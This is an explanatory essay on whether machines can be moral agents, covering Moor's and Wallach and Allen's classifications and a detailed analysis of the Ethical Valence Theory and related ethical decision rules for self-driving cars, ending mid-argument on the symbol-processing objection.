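# Can machines be moral agents without moral understanding?

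## What does it mean to call a machine a moral agent?

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Normal adult humans are the standard example, while hammers and hurricanes are not moral agents. Machine ethics, a field that philosophers and computer scientists built up in the early 2000s, studies whether a machine could be a moral agent, and how to build machines that make acceptable decisions in the meantime. Much of the disagreement over whether machines could be moral agents is about moral understanding, which means grasping why an action is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge new cases. Some machines already limit the harm they do without this understanding.

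*LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a design for a robot vacuum that spares ladybirds, which an ordinary one would suck up with anything else small in its path. Colour sensors pick out red or yellow objects, and pattern recognition checks for dots on the wings. Image recognition then classifies the whole object, because a piece of pizza can also be red and spotted. The machine follows a decision tree (a fixed sequence of questions, each answer leading to the next) to determine whether something is in the way, whether it is an animal, and how big it is. A cat is too large to be sucked up, but for a ladybird the machine stops. Robophilosophy's *The Robot Called HAPPY HEDGEHOG*, a page on a later lawnmower that spares hedgehogs, lists LADYBIRD among nine of Bendel's inventions that exist as actual machines.

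Asking whether a vacuum cleaner is a moral agent means asking three questions: does it behave acceptably, does it act for moral reasons, and can anyone fairly blame it when things go wrong?

The vacuum behaves acceptably, at least to someone who likes ladybirds. But some people use a vacuum specifically to get rid of spiders, and Bendel would let them buy a version that doesn't spare spiders. On his view, a vacuum in a private home should follow its owner's morality.

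It is harder to say whether the vacuum acts for moral reasons. Bendel attaches comments to the branches of the decision tree, and some of these are moral justifications, but they are there for the developers, who use them to defend their choices and can print them in the manual. The machine runs on the branches. Bendel also mentions that a vacuum that can classify what it is about to suck up could save dropped jewellery. If the developers replaced the comment "do not kill harmless animals" with "earrings are expensive" and retrained the image recognition, the machine would work in the same way as before. A person who steps around a ladybird because pointless killing is wrong has a different reason from a person who steps around an earring, even if they move in the same way, but it is difficult to find that difference in the vacuum.

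It is difficult, but perhaps not impossible, to argue that a machine can act for moral reasons. On a standard account that goes back to David Hume, a reason for acting is a belief together with a "pro-attitude", a state that favours bringing something about. A robot vacuum that stops for ladybirds has one internal state that tracks them and another that makes it stop. On a loose definition of belief, these two states together could count as a reason. It would take a further argument to show that the reason is a moral one.

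As for blame, nobody resents a vacuum cleaner, or not for long. They clean the camera or send it back to the shop.

### Agents, patients and kinds of responsibility

The counterpart of a moral agent is a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes the pair as actors and recipients. The vacuum's owner is both, and the vacuum is neither. The ladybird is at most a patient, and people disagree even about that. Philosophers commonly assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient, because this is true of humans, who can be wronged as babies, before they can do wrong. Semler sees no obvious reason why it must be true of everything. The idea of a machine that could do wrong but could not be wronged is at least coherent.

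"Responsibility" needs more care because it has several meanings, which the vacuum case distinguishes. Suppose dust settles on the camera and the machine sucks up a ladybird after all.

The vacuum caused the death, so it is causally responsible for it. But something can be causally responsible for harm without being an agent. In Semler's example, a pedestrian slips on a patch of ice. The ice caused the injury but did nothing wrong, because it did not act in the sense that agents do.

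Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and their action that makes praise or blame appropriate. Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone responsible for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples. A young child can cause an outcome before developing the capacities that responsibility requires. An adult with those capacities may flip a switch and set off an explosion that nobody could have expected. The encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for responsibility that most accounts share: the person must be causally connected to the outcome, be able to know and consider the possible consequences, and act freely.

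The vacuum meets the first condition. It fails the second because nothing in it represents what a death is or why one might matter, and few people would say it meets the third. A developer who knew that dust blinds the camera and shipped the product anyway meets all three. A developer who tested carefully and could not have foreseen the fault does not, and then perhaps no one is to blame for the ladybird's death. When a machine causes a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, philosophers call it a responsibility gap.

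Legal liability is a duty under the law to pay compensation or bear a penalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility*, analyses of liability serve a practical need to compensate people who have suffered harm. Liability can arise without blame. If the machine chews up a guest's earring, a court may order the manufacturer to pay even if everyone at the company took reasonable care. A developer who leaves out the insect sensor from indifference, on the other hand, may deserve some criticism without being legally liable for harm to ladybirds.

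Acting wrongly is different from being to blame for it. In Semler's example, a child named Suzie punches a classmate. The punch was wrong even though children are not fully responsible for their actions, but it would be odd to blame Suzie as one would blame an adult. Semler therefore separates "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be right or wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, who can also deserve blame. Deontic agency is less demanding than the notion of moral agency at the top of this section, so it is easier for machines to meet. Semler still requires deontic agents to act intentionally and to have moral concepts, and the vacuum does neither.

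### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

In 2006 the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor proposed a classification of ethical machines that people in the field still use. Its four categories range from trivial ethical agency to the kind humans have.

An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) gives the example of a digital watch that helps its owner to be on time. A more serious example is the robot jockey, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders when camel racers in Qatar adopted it.

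An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cash machine that pays out the right amount and caps daily withdrawals, and a cockpit alarm that goes off when the plane is too near the ground. Moor calls this a kind of built-in virtue. A computer that sends spam because of a virus has a built-in vice instead, which makes it an implicit unethical agent.

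An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor had to turn to fiction for an example, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. The first law forbids them to injure a human being.

A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about things). A normal adult human is an example.

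Moor uses the word "agent" broadly. He counts a wristwatch as one, though it is not an agent in any sense relevant to blame. His first two kinds, ethical-impact agents and implicit agents, are better read as two ways a machine can matter morally. LADYBIRD is an implicit agent, like the cash machine. The interesting claims are all about explicit agents, which Moor thought were the right target for research.

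Moor holds that explicit agents act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. Immanuel Kant draws a similar contrast with a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, and so acts according to duty but not from it. Moor also hopes that explicit agents will one day act on the basis of "a moral understanding", but he reserves consciousness for the fourth kind of agent. So, on Moor's view, a machine could have moral understanding without being conscious.

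Moor argues for this by analogy with chess. A chess program has neither consciousness nor free will, but it plays good chess because it receives the right information and processes it well. Moor sees no reason why ethics should be different. One reply is that people agree on who won a chess game but disagree about ethics. Moor recognizes this disagreement and would therefore rather judge a robot by the justifications it offers than by how often its verdicts match human ones. That is sensible, but a system might produce a persuasive justification that had nothing to do with how it reached its decision. The justification would then be poor evidence that the system was acting from ethics.

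In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) wrote that an explicit agent will have general ethical principles, "or at least act as if it had". He dropped that qualification from the 2009 version. He may have thought the change harmless, because both articles recommend what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating a complex system as if it had beliefs and goals whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Whether a machine has principles or only acts as if it had them makes little difference to prediction, but it may determine whether the machine is a moral agent.

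Moor also does not think that anyone can blame an explicit agent, though people could hold it causally responsible and then repair it. Moor's explicit agents are therefore not moral agents by the definition at the start of this section, because they do not meet its condition about responsibility, even if they might meet the one about reasons.

The steps in the scheme also differ greatly in size. Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, has pointed out that the step from ethical-impact to implicit agents is fairly small, the step to explicit agents is much bigger, and a "huge gulf" separates explicit agents from full agents. Even so, the scheme is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025) examined whether its categories are still useful to regulators now that the European Union has an AI Act.

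### Autonomy and sensitivity

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen placed technologies on two continuous scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations, rather than sorting them into categories. They used "autonomy" in its engineering sense, meaning how far a system can carry out its tasks without a human directing it. Moral philosophers use the word for acting on one's own authentic motives, and a machine can be highly autonomous in the engineering sense without having any such motives.

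A machine's autonomy and its sensitivity to moral considerations vary independently. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has no autonomy, but its design reflects a little concern for children. An autopilot is highly autonomous but has almost no sensitivity to moral considerations. MedEthEx, a program that teaches medical ethics, deals with moral considerations but does nothing on its own.

Machines pass through three levels as they move up the scales. At the level of *operational morality*, the designers know roughly what the system will meet and program its responses in advance. Wallach said in a later talk at the Carnegie Council that this was basically what existed at the time. At the level of *functional morality*, the machine can evaluate courses of action for itself. Wallach argues in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that a machine needs some way of doing this if it is likely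 to meet circumstances its designers could not anticipate. The third level is *full moral agency*, which Wallach tries to play down as speculative.

Four examples give an idea of the range.

| | Autonomy | Sensitivity to moral considerations | Level (Wallach and Allen) | Kind (Moor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low | None, or a fixed frost guard | Operational at most | Ethical-impact, or implicit with the frost guard |
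| Self-driving car | High, on the road | Limited to features its designers marked | Between operational and functional | Implicit, shading into explicit |
| Language-model agent | High, over many tasks | Wide in what it can describe, disputed in what lies behind that | Functional | Explicit, if acting "as if" is enough |
| Adult human | High | High | Full | Full |

A thermostat is easy to rule out as a moral agent because it responds only to temperature, even though it may matter a great deal to an elderly tenant in January. A self-driving car is a harder case because it handles traffic that no engineer scripted. It also brakes harder for a pedestrian than for a plastic bag, because its designers gave more weight to avoiding pedestrians.

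Language-model agents are hard to classify. In these programs, a model trained on huge amounts of text chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searching files, writing code or sending messages. Moor wrote that the most serious objection to robot ethics was that computers lacked common sense and coped badly outside well-defined domains. That objection is much weaker now. A current language model can discuss a moral problem that nobody listed for it, name the considerations on each side and defend a verdict. This is the kind of evidence Moor asked for, but it is unclear what this evidence proves. In a conversation for the Carnegie Council, Allen recalled an experimental online moral adviser that users could set off with quite simple keywords. A system can be sensitive to the words people use to discuss morality without being sensitive to what those words are about, and its position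 on the second scale depends on which kind of sensitivity one measures. Semler examined language models in detail and found only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires.

Wallach and Allen used the term "artificial moral agent" for a machine built to make and act on moral decisions, whether or not it is a moral agent in the full sense. They could leave that question open because their aim was to build machines that behave well. Semler objects that the term makes it easy to assume, without an argument, that these machines are moral agents in the full sense. Allen has defended at least the word "artificial", saying in an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) that without it people risk losing sight of their own role in shaping these systems.

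Some philosophers, including Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, hold that a machine can be a moral agent without moral understanding. Others hold that moral agency requires moral understanding and that a machine could acquire it, which is roughly Semler's view of responsible agency. Deflationists hold that machines have neither agency nor understanding of this kind, and that the moral agents are the people who design, manufacture and deploy them.

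## What is tactical ethical sensitivity, and how does it work in a car?

Deflationists deny that machines are moral agents, but they still need to say what a self-driving car should do when a child runs into the road. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, the philosophers and roboticists Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) hold that a machine cannot make ethical decisions because it does not know what its own symbols mean. But they want cars to have "a tactical form of ethical sensitivity", the capacity to limit harm by adjusting their actions to morally important features that designers marked in advance.

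The LADYBIRD vacuum has a little tactical ethical sensitivity, with one marked feature and one response. A car needs many more marked features, and also a response for when it is too late to stop.

### The coffee machine

Evans and colleagues use an imaginary coffee machine to explain why a machine without moral agency would need ethics in its program as well as good brakes. An ordinary coffee machine responds to a command by dispensing coffee when a customer inserts a coin. The imaginary one has no coin slot. Customers stand in front of it and look at it intensely, and it calculates whether to give them a cup. One day somebody notices that it serves young men but never old women.

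The machine has no concept of age or gender, but the women still have no coffee and can fairly call this discrimination. Evans and colleagues call such a device a spontaneously acting machine, meaning one that starts actions affecting people without needing a command for each. It does not choose its own purposes, so it lacks free will in any interesting sense. But its effects matter to people, so its designers have to build in limits on what it can do to them.

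The problem seems to arise because a program, rather than a person, decides who gets what in each case. Spontaneity probably isn't what matters, since a coin-operated machine that took old women's money and gave them nothing would discriminate no less than one that acts spontaneously, even though it would be responding to a command. The same problem arises in cars. A passenger gives one command, an address, and the software then decides how close to pass each cyclist on the way.

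### Structural and tactical ethics

Much of AI ethics concerns how companies design, sell and run their systems. For example, a carmaker should disclose what its car cannot do, and a service provider should not collect data about road users for vague purposes. Evans and colleagues call this *structural ethics*, and it usually covers transparency, privacy and accountability.

Structural ethics gives no guidance when two people need something and there is only enough for one. Suppose the coffee machine has one dose of sugar left, and both a very thirsty customer and a bystander with dangerously low blood sugar want it. Even an excellent company privacy policy doesn't help decide who should get it.

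*Tactical ethics* supplies rules for cases like this. Engineers first specify the conditions in which the machine will work, called its operational design domain. For a car, this might be a motorway in dry weather. Human experts then list the "marks of ethical salience" in that domain, which are facts that may matter morally, such as that someone is the car's passenger or that caffeine can harm children. Finally, the experts write *profiles*, procedures for responding to those facts when people's interests conflict. A profile for the coffee machine might be first come, first served, with no caffeine for children and at most six cups a day for anyone. A profile for a car might put the passenger's safety first in an unavoidable collision, unless that would kill somebody else.

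The experts may borrow from moral theories, but they should aim at common-sense morality and use surveys to find out what people find acceptable. The goal is a car whose behaviour the public can accept, which is not obviously the same as a car that does the right thing. Evans and colleagues say that such a machine behaves "as if" it were a moral agent. Moor used the same words as a hedge about his explicit agents, but Evans and colleagues think this is all a machine needs to do.

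The word "tactical" also has an older, purely technical meaning in driving software, which usually has three layers. The strategic layer plans the route, the tactical layer chooses manoeuvres in response to nearby traffic, and the operational layer works the steering and brakes. The two meanings are compatible because the ethical rules constrain the tactical layer, where the software deals with other people.

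### Claims, valences and profiles

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) sets out a method for cars called the Ethical Valence Theory, which combines claims, valences and profiles.

Everyone in or near the car has a *claim* that it not hurt them. The worse the injury would be, the stronger the claim, so a pedestrian often has a stronger claim than a passenger with a seat belt and an airbag. Philosophers would call a claim a *pro tanto* reason, which counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed by stronger reasons. In ordinary traffic the car can usually satisfy every claim by not hitting anyone. When it can't satisfy them all, it should act on the strongest claim.

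A *valence* reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect a particular person. The authors do not fix the criteria. They mention age, height, gender, whether a cyclist wears a helmet and whether an adult is pushing a pushchair, all of which a car's cameras could detect. Their sample ranking has six classes:

| Class | Road user |
|---|---|
| A | Child or teenager on foot |
| B | Person over 65 on foot |
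| C | Child or teenager in a vehicle |
| D | Person over 65 in a vehicle |
| E | Other adult on foot |
| F | Other adult in a vehicle |

A vehicle takes its rank from the people in it, and the one with more occupants in the higher classes comes first.

The same fact can affect both a claim and a valence. Older people are more likely to die in a collision, which strengthens their claim. Societies may also differ in whether they give special importance to the elderly or prefer to save the young, and that preference belongs in the valence. Designers who confuse the claim with the valence will count age twice or for the wrong reason.

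Some criteria would also change how people behave. In an example that Evans and colleagues take from the engineer Noah Goodall, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one wears a helmet. Hitting the one with the helmet would probably do less damage, but if cars did this routinely, riders would have a reason not to wear helmets. Hitting the one without a helmet would look like a punishment for breaking the law. It might be best to leave helmets out of the ranking, even though they affect how badly a rider gets hurt.

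A *profile* is the rule that turns claims and valences into a choice. The 2020 paper works with two:

- Under *risk-averse altruism*, the car protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the risk to its own passengers is not severe.
- Under *threshold egoism*, the car protects its own passengers, as long as the risk to anyone with a higher valence is not severe.

Both profiles give passengers a special place, because people expect some loyalty from their own car. The authors fear that a perfectly impartial car would seem to its owner like a "morally superior robot villain", a phrase from the philosopher Derek Leben. They do not say which profile is right. They regard choosing the profile, like choosing the valences, as a way for humans to control the car.

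The Ethical Valence Theory borrows from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon expects the person who acts to think about which principles pass that test. In this theory, the designers do that thinking, and the car acts on whichever principle they installed. The car can respond differently to a child and a wall, but it plays no part in deciding why the difference matters.

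### From a dilemma to a number

In the 2020 version, the ethical procedure takes over only when the car faces a dilemma. The planner checks each available action against three duties: keep the passengers out of danger, keep other road users out of danger, and obey the traffic rules. A dilemma arises when every available action breaks at least one duty, so it can be mild. For example, a car that can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a solid line should cross it, because avoiding harm to people outranks the traffic rules.

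The planner is a Markov decision process, a standard way of choosing actions under uncertainty. It represents the car's possible states (position, direction, speed and steering angle), the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward for each result. In normal driving, the software picks the actions with the highest expected total reward over time. In a dilemma, it plans only one step ahead because the crash comes next.

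It then estimates how much each possible crash would hurt each road user:

harm = *c* × |*v*<sub>f</sub> − *v*<sub>i</sub>|

Here *v*<sub>i</sub> is the road user's velocity just before the impact and *v*<sub>f</sub> the velocity just after it, so the formula multiplies the change in velocity by a vulnerability constant *c*. In the model, two cars that collide move on together at a velocity given by the conservation of momentum, so the lighter car's velocity changes more. A car that hits a wall stops. When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian takes on the car's velocity and the car, being so much heavier, keeps its own, so the formula gives zero harm for the people inside the car.

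The constant is *c* = 1/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a serious injury at that speed. A serious injury is one doctors grade 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 6. If serious injury is almost impossible, *c* is close to 1 and harm is about equal to the change in velocity. If the probability is one half, *c* is 2 and harm is twice the change in velocity.

Steering is imperfect, so the software also computes *expected harm* by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In the paper's example, the car takes the chosen action with probability 0.8 and each neighbouring action with probability 0.1. An action at the far left or far right has only one neighbour, so it succeeds with probability 0.9.

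The profiles also need a definition of "severe", for which the paper uses speed differences at which roughly one person in ten would suffer a serious injury. The limit for hitting a pedestrian is 6.94 metres per second (25 km/h). For collisions between vehicles, the limit is 7.78 (28 km/h) from the front, 10.56 from the rear, 5.56 on the driver's side and 6.39 on the passenger's side. The vehicle limits come from American data on belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55. However, the sample ranking gives special treatment to children and people over 65, whom those data exclude.

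### A child, another car and a wall

Evans and colleagues apply the theory to an invented emergency. A self-driving car is carrying a child and two adults. Another child is on foot directly ahead, a small Citroën C-Zero with a child and an older person inside is to the left, and a wall is to the right. The self-driving car cannot avoid all three. The child on foot has the highest valence, followed by the people in the Citroën and then the self-driving car's own passengers.

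The paper runs the case at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and again at 7.5 (27 km/h). The table brings its figures together.

| Car's speed (m/s) | What it hits | Speed difference (m/s) | Over the limit? | Harm to own passengers if this happens | Expected harm: own passengers | Expected harm: child on foot | Expected harm: Citroën |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Citroën | 23.1 | Yes | 8.77 | 7.02 | 1.57 | 15.12 |
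| 15 | Child | 14.1 | Yes | 0 | 2.46 | 12.57 | 1.68 |
| 15 | Wall | 14.2 | Yes | 15.80 | 12.64 | 1.57 | 0 |
| 7.5 | Citroën | 14.87 | Yes | 5.10 | 4.08 | 0.56 | 9.76 |
| 7.5 | Child | 5.63 | No | 0 | 1.12 | 4.51 | 1.08 |
| 7.5 | Wall | 6.07 | No | 6.07 | 4.86 | 0.56 | 0 |

At 15 metres per second, the altruist car chooses to hit the child. The altruist setting requires that the car's own passengers face no severe risk, but every option exceeds the limit for that risk. The software therefore minimizes the passengers' expected harm, which is lowest if the car aims for the child. That harm, 2.46 in the table, comes entirely from the chance of missing the child, with one chance in ten of hitting the Citroën and one in ten of hitting the wall: 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 ≈ 2.46.

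The egoist car hits the wall. Its condition that nobody with a higher valence faces severe risk also fails, because a collision would be severe for the child and for the people in the Citroën. The software therefore minimizes the expected harm to them, and hitting the wall is best for all of them.

At 7.5 metres per second, the two cars' choices swap. Hitting the wall is now under the limit, so the altruist car can protect the child. The child's expected harm is 0.56 whether the car hits the wall or the Citroën, but hitting the Citroën is still over the limit, so the car hits the wall. Hitting the child is also under the limit, so the egoist car can favour its passengers. It hits the child because that gives the passengers the lowest expected harm, 1.12.

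The names of the profiles are misleading at high speed. Each profile sets whom the car protects but makes an exception for severe risk, and high speed triggers that exception. The altruist car then protects its own passengers, and the egoist car protects everyone else. If somebody chose the altruist setting to spare children, the car would spare a child at 27 km/h, when the child would probably escape serious injury anyway, but run the child over at 54 km/h, when the child most needs protecting.

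The exception is defensible because few people think that passengers must accept death or disabling injury to save a stranger. But at high speed the altruist car ignores the child's injuries altogether instead of weighing them against the passengers'. It would do the same if the 12.57 in the table were a thousand. Evans and colleagues recognize that countless compromises between the two sides are possible, and say that they chose opposing profiles, each maximizing the safety of only one road user.

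The published figures contain a small inconsistency. The wall and the Citroën are at the edges, so aiming at either should succeed with probability 0.9. The paper uses 0.9 for the harm to the Citroën but 0.8 for the harm to the car's own passengers. Using 0.9 throughout would make the passengers' expected harm at the higher speed 7.89 if the car aimed at the Citroën and 14.22 if it aimed at the wall, but it wouldn't change any of the four choices.

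The vulnerability constant is a bigger worry. Dividing harm by speed difference at the higher speed gives about 1.11 for both the child on foot and the passengers who hit the wall. This implies that a child struck at 50 km/h is only as fragile as a belted passenger in a crash at the same speed, which is hard to believe. The problem doesn't affect the altruist and egoist profiles, since neither compares the child's harm with the passengers', but it would matter for any rule that did.

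### What changed in 2023

Evans and colleagues offered rules of exactly that kind in 2023. They also extended valences to ordinary driving.

In an earlier version of their planner, every collision carried the same fixed penalty, and driving close to somebody cost the same whoever it was. The 2023 version multiplies both penalties by a weight, *w*, that depends on the valence of the other road user relative to the car's passengers. While there is no collision, the reward is:

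reward = driving performance + traffic-rule term + sum of (*w* × closeness penalty) over all nearby road users

A collision replaces all of this with *w* times the collision penalty. When the car approaches someone whose claim takes priority over its passengers', *w* is larger, so slowing down or moving over scores better than carrying on, though the planner treats *w* only as a number.

This extension is hard to reconcile with the same chapter's assertion that a car in normal conditions can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, so that only structural ethics applies. If that were true, the weights would have no purpose. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, points out that even a routine choice of distance determines how much risk each person bears, since a car that moves closer to a cyclist makes a collision more likely and the expected injury worse. The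 equations seem right, but the assertion about normal conditions seems too optimistic.

For dilemmas, the chapter offers three further rules, each modelled on a moral theory.

The *contractarian* rule follows John Rawls, who held that inequalities must benefit everyone, including the worst off. It requires the car to keep the largest expected harm as small as possible and everyone else's below a danger threshold. The car must also obey the traffic code, which reverses the priority of 2020. It must not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation, so it may never mount the pavement, for example. If no option keeps the harms below the threshold, the car uses valences to decide whose safety comes first.

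Under the *utilitarian* rule, the car adds up everyone's expected harm, with or without valence weights, and chooses the action with the smallest total. In 2020 the authors wanted to rule this out because they thought each person's claim should count separately, but in 2023 they included it as one option among several.

The *egalitarian* rule is meant to stop the car from putting all the harm on one person. It multiplies each person's expected harm by a measure of how unequal the outcome is, so very unequal outcomes score badly even when the total harm is low.

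The chapter does not rerun the emergency with these rules, but the 2020 figures allow a rough test. Leaving valences aside, the utilitarian totals at the higher speed are 23.71 for the Citroën, 16.71 for the child and 14.21 for the wall. The wall has the lowest total, so the car hits it, as it does at the lower speed. However, these totals count each vehicle as one road user, although the self-driving car has three people in it and the Citroën has two. Counting every person separately gives 23.31 for the child and 39.49 for the wall, and the car hits the child at both speeds. The programming choice between counting vehicles and counting people therefore determines which child gets hurt in this case.

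The core of the contractarian rule, making the largest expected harm as small as possible, also selects the child on foot. At the higher speed the margin is tiny, with a worst harm of 12.57 if the car aims at the child and 12.64 if it aims at the wall. If the vulnerability constant were a quarter higher for the child, which doesn't seem excessive, the same rule would pick the wall at both speeds. So even after a designer has chosen between Rawls and Mill, the outcome can depend on an estimate of how easily children are injured. According to the paper, detailed data on collision severity are mostly in private databases.

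### Ranking people by age

The sample ranking in the Ethical Valence Theory sorts people by age. The most obvious objection to the worked example is that Germany rejected this kind of ranking before the paper came out. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel that the German transport minister appointed and a former constitutional judge chaired, issued twenty rules. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features in unavoidable accidents, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.

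Evans and colleagues discuss the rule and do not claim that their theory complies with it. They concede that the theory "quite clearly discriminates between different road users" and that some people will object, but they answer that it does not depend on age. Designers who accept the German rule can instead rank people by circumstances, for example by distinguishing cyclists from pedestrians. Categories based on the vulnerability of each type of road user may be enough to satisfy the rule. In 2023 they added that valences should not measure popularity. They think the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a car should kill, arguably did this.

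This answer partly works, but it requires a narrow reading of "vulnerability", since ranking people by bodily frailty would bring back the "physical constitution" that the rule forbids. Removing age also changes one of the four choices in the example. If pedestrians rank above people in vehicles and nothing else counts, the egoist car at 15 metres per second hits the Citroën instead of the wall. The original ranking gave the people in the Citroën a higher valence because of their ages. Without it, the car only has to spare the child on foot, and it can do that with less harm to its own passengers by driving into the Citroën.

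A defender of age rankings could reply that the rankings treat everyone equally over a whole life, because everyone is young before they are old. The commission uses a similar argument about the number of victims. It accepts that programming a car to reduce that number could be justified if it lowers the risk to every road user equally, before anyone knows who the victims will be, and it compares this to vaccination. Rule 9 contains no such exception for age.

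Other parts of the report are harder to reconcile with the Ethical Valence Theory. Under Rule 8, genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend too much on the particular situation to be standardized or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission imagines a driver on a hillside road who must either go over the edge or head towards a group of children. The driver can decide whether to risk their own death, whereas a programmer who chose years earlier would have made that decision for them, even if it was the correct one. This objection applies to any profile written in advance, including one that leaves out age.

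A car with no rule for dilemmas still does something in them. It may brake in a straight line and hit whoever is ahead. The commission prefers cars that drive defensively enough to avoid dilemmas, which is sensible but does not cover the cases that remain. When several people are already in immediate danger, the commission thought it reasonable to save as many as possible, but it reached no consensus and asked for more research. It also held that nobody is obliged to sacrifice themselves for others, and that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who had no part in them. At high speed, the altruist car follows the first of these two principles but breaks the second if the child on foot counts as uninvolved.

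The ban on personal features later became law. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes a July 2021 statute for cars that drive themselves within approved areas. If such a car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, its accident-prevention system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. Lütge, who sat on the commission, and his co-authors find the statute less detailed than the commission's rules. It does not define a personal characteristic, or specify whether a car may prefer to hit a jaywalker over someone obeying the law, or whether it may consider how many people it would hit. The statute would therefore prohibit a valence for age in these cars but might allow one for jaywalking.

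### Newer planners and the cars on the road

More recent work has mostly shifted from unavoidable crashes to how a car distributes risk in ordinary traffic. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that the same manoeuvre can pose different risks to two road users. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot can detect that driver clearly and may correctly judge the move safe for itself, but the other driver faces more risk because they have not seen the car coming.

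Their planner can minimize the risk to its own car (egoistic), the risk to everyone else (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). They tested all three in 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merges and motorway driving. Compared with egoistic planning, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put the car in considerable danger without making other people consistently much safer than the collective version did. In the simulations, the other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about the car. Still, the results suggest that in ordinary driving a car can reduce the risk to others with a fairly small increase in its own, without anyone having to rank children against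 pensioners.

The paper describes the collective car's behaviour as "a form of self-reflection", because the planner estimates how predictable the car's manoeuvre will be to others and holds back when it is likely to surprise them. This is useful, but it consists of one more estimate in a cost function, which a designer could add without giving the car any idea of what it is like to be surprised by a car.

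In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a planner by trial and error in a simulator that replays real traffic recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. The planner earns rewards for good driving and must keep an "ethical risk" score low. This score adds together the average risk to everyone, the inequality between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, which are roughly the three concerns that Evans and colleagues had offered as alternatives. Dangerous moments are rare in normal traffic, so the training replays them more often than they occur. The resulting planner produced less ethical risk than the versions Li and Okhrin compared it with and still drove well.

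Li and Okhrin say they treat all road users equally. Their ethical cost does, but their reward function subtracts 10 points for a collision with a vehicle and 15 for one with a pedestrian or cyclist. These penalties are in effect valences, of a kind that German law probably allows. They suggest how easily such weights can enter a system as part of ordinary engineering.

If designers use weights, someone has to find out what the public accepts. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, asked 100 people to rate the relevance of different considerations in traffic scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5. In life-or-death situations, physical harm scored highest, at 4.61, and social status lowest, at 1.86. Participants rated the car's obedience to the law as more relevant in ordinary driving (3.07) than when lives were at stake (2.42),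 and did the same for avoiding damage to the car (3.80 against 2.01).

In the 2023 theory, a road user's valence weight stays the same in all situations. The findings mildly support that choice, because the considerations closest to a valence, such as perceived vulnerability and social status, did not differ clearly between ordinary and critical scenarios. However, the participants were recruited on a campus and none was older than 34, so they are a poor guide to what the public thinks about sparing the young.

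Little is public about how cars already on the road handle ethical choices. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an article by Astrid Rakow of the German Aerospace Center and four co-authors, says that today's autonomous systems are not designed to explicitly account for conflicts between values. Developers typically optimize them for safety and efficiency. Rakow and her co-authors propose that designers specify which values take priority under which conditions, and have the car hand the decision to a passenger or fleet operator when the ranking doesn't settle it. That could help a car choose between punctuality and saving energy, but it would be no use in the half-second before a crash.

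Their statement is general and is not an audit of any manufacturer's software. A car can also have some tactical ethical sensitivity without an explicit ranking of values. For example, a car that brakes harder for a pedestrian than for a plastic bag has some, even if nobody at the company thought of this as ethics.

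## Do machines only process symbols?

A car that gives extra weight to a child on foot handles that weight as one number among many. Evans and colleagues think a computer cannot do anything else with it, and this is their main reason for denying that machines make ethical decisions. Their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Computers can only run algorithms.
2. Algorithms manipulate symbols and numbers without any grasp of what these stand for. Programmers and users supply the meaning.
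3. Machine learning doesn't change this, because a learned model only captures correlations between features of its data.
4. Values such as dignity and justice are not computable. Nobody can describe them explicitly to a machine, and respecting them takes more than deduction or statistics about past situations.
5. So machines cannot make ethical decisions, although what they do can have ethical effects on people.

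Nobody in this debate disputes premise 1. Premise 3 extends premise 2 to systems that learn, but Evans and colleagues overstate the point when they write that such systems have no causal link between inputs and outputs. In a trained network, the input causes the output. They probably mean that the network learns correlations in its data rather than causes in the world. That is often true, but correlations can still be informative. A barometer's reading carries information about rain even though it doesn't cause rain.

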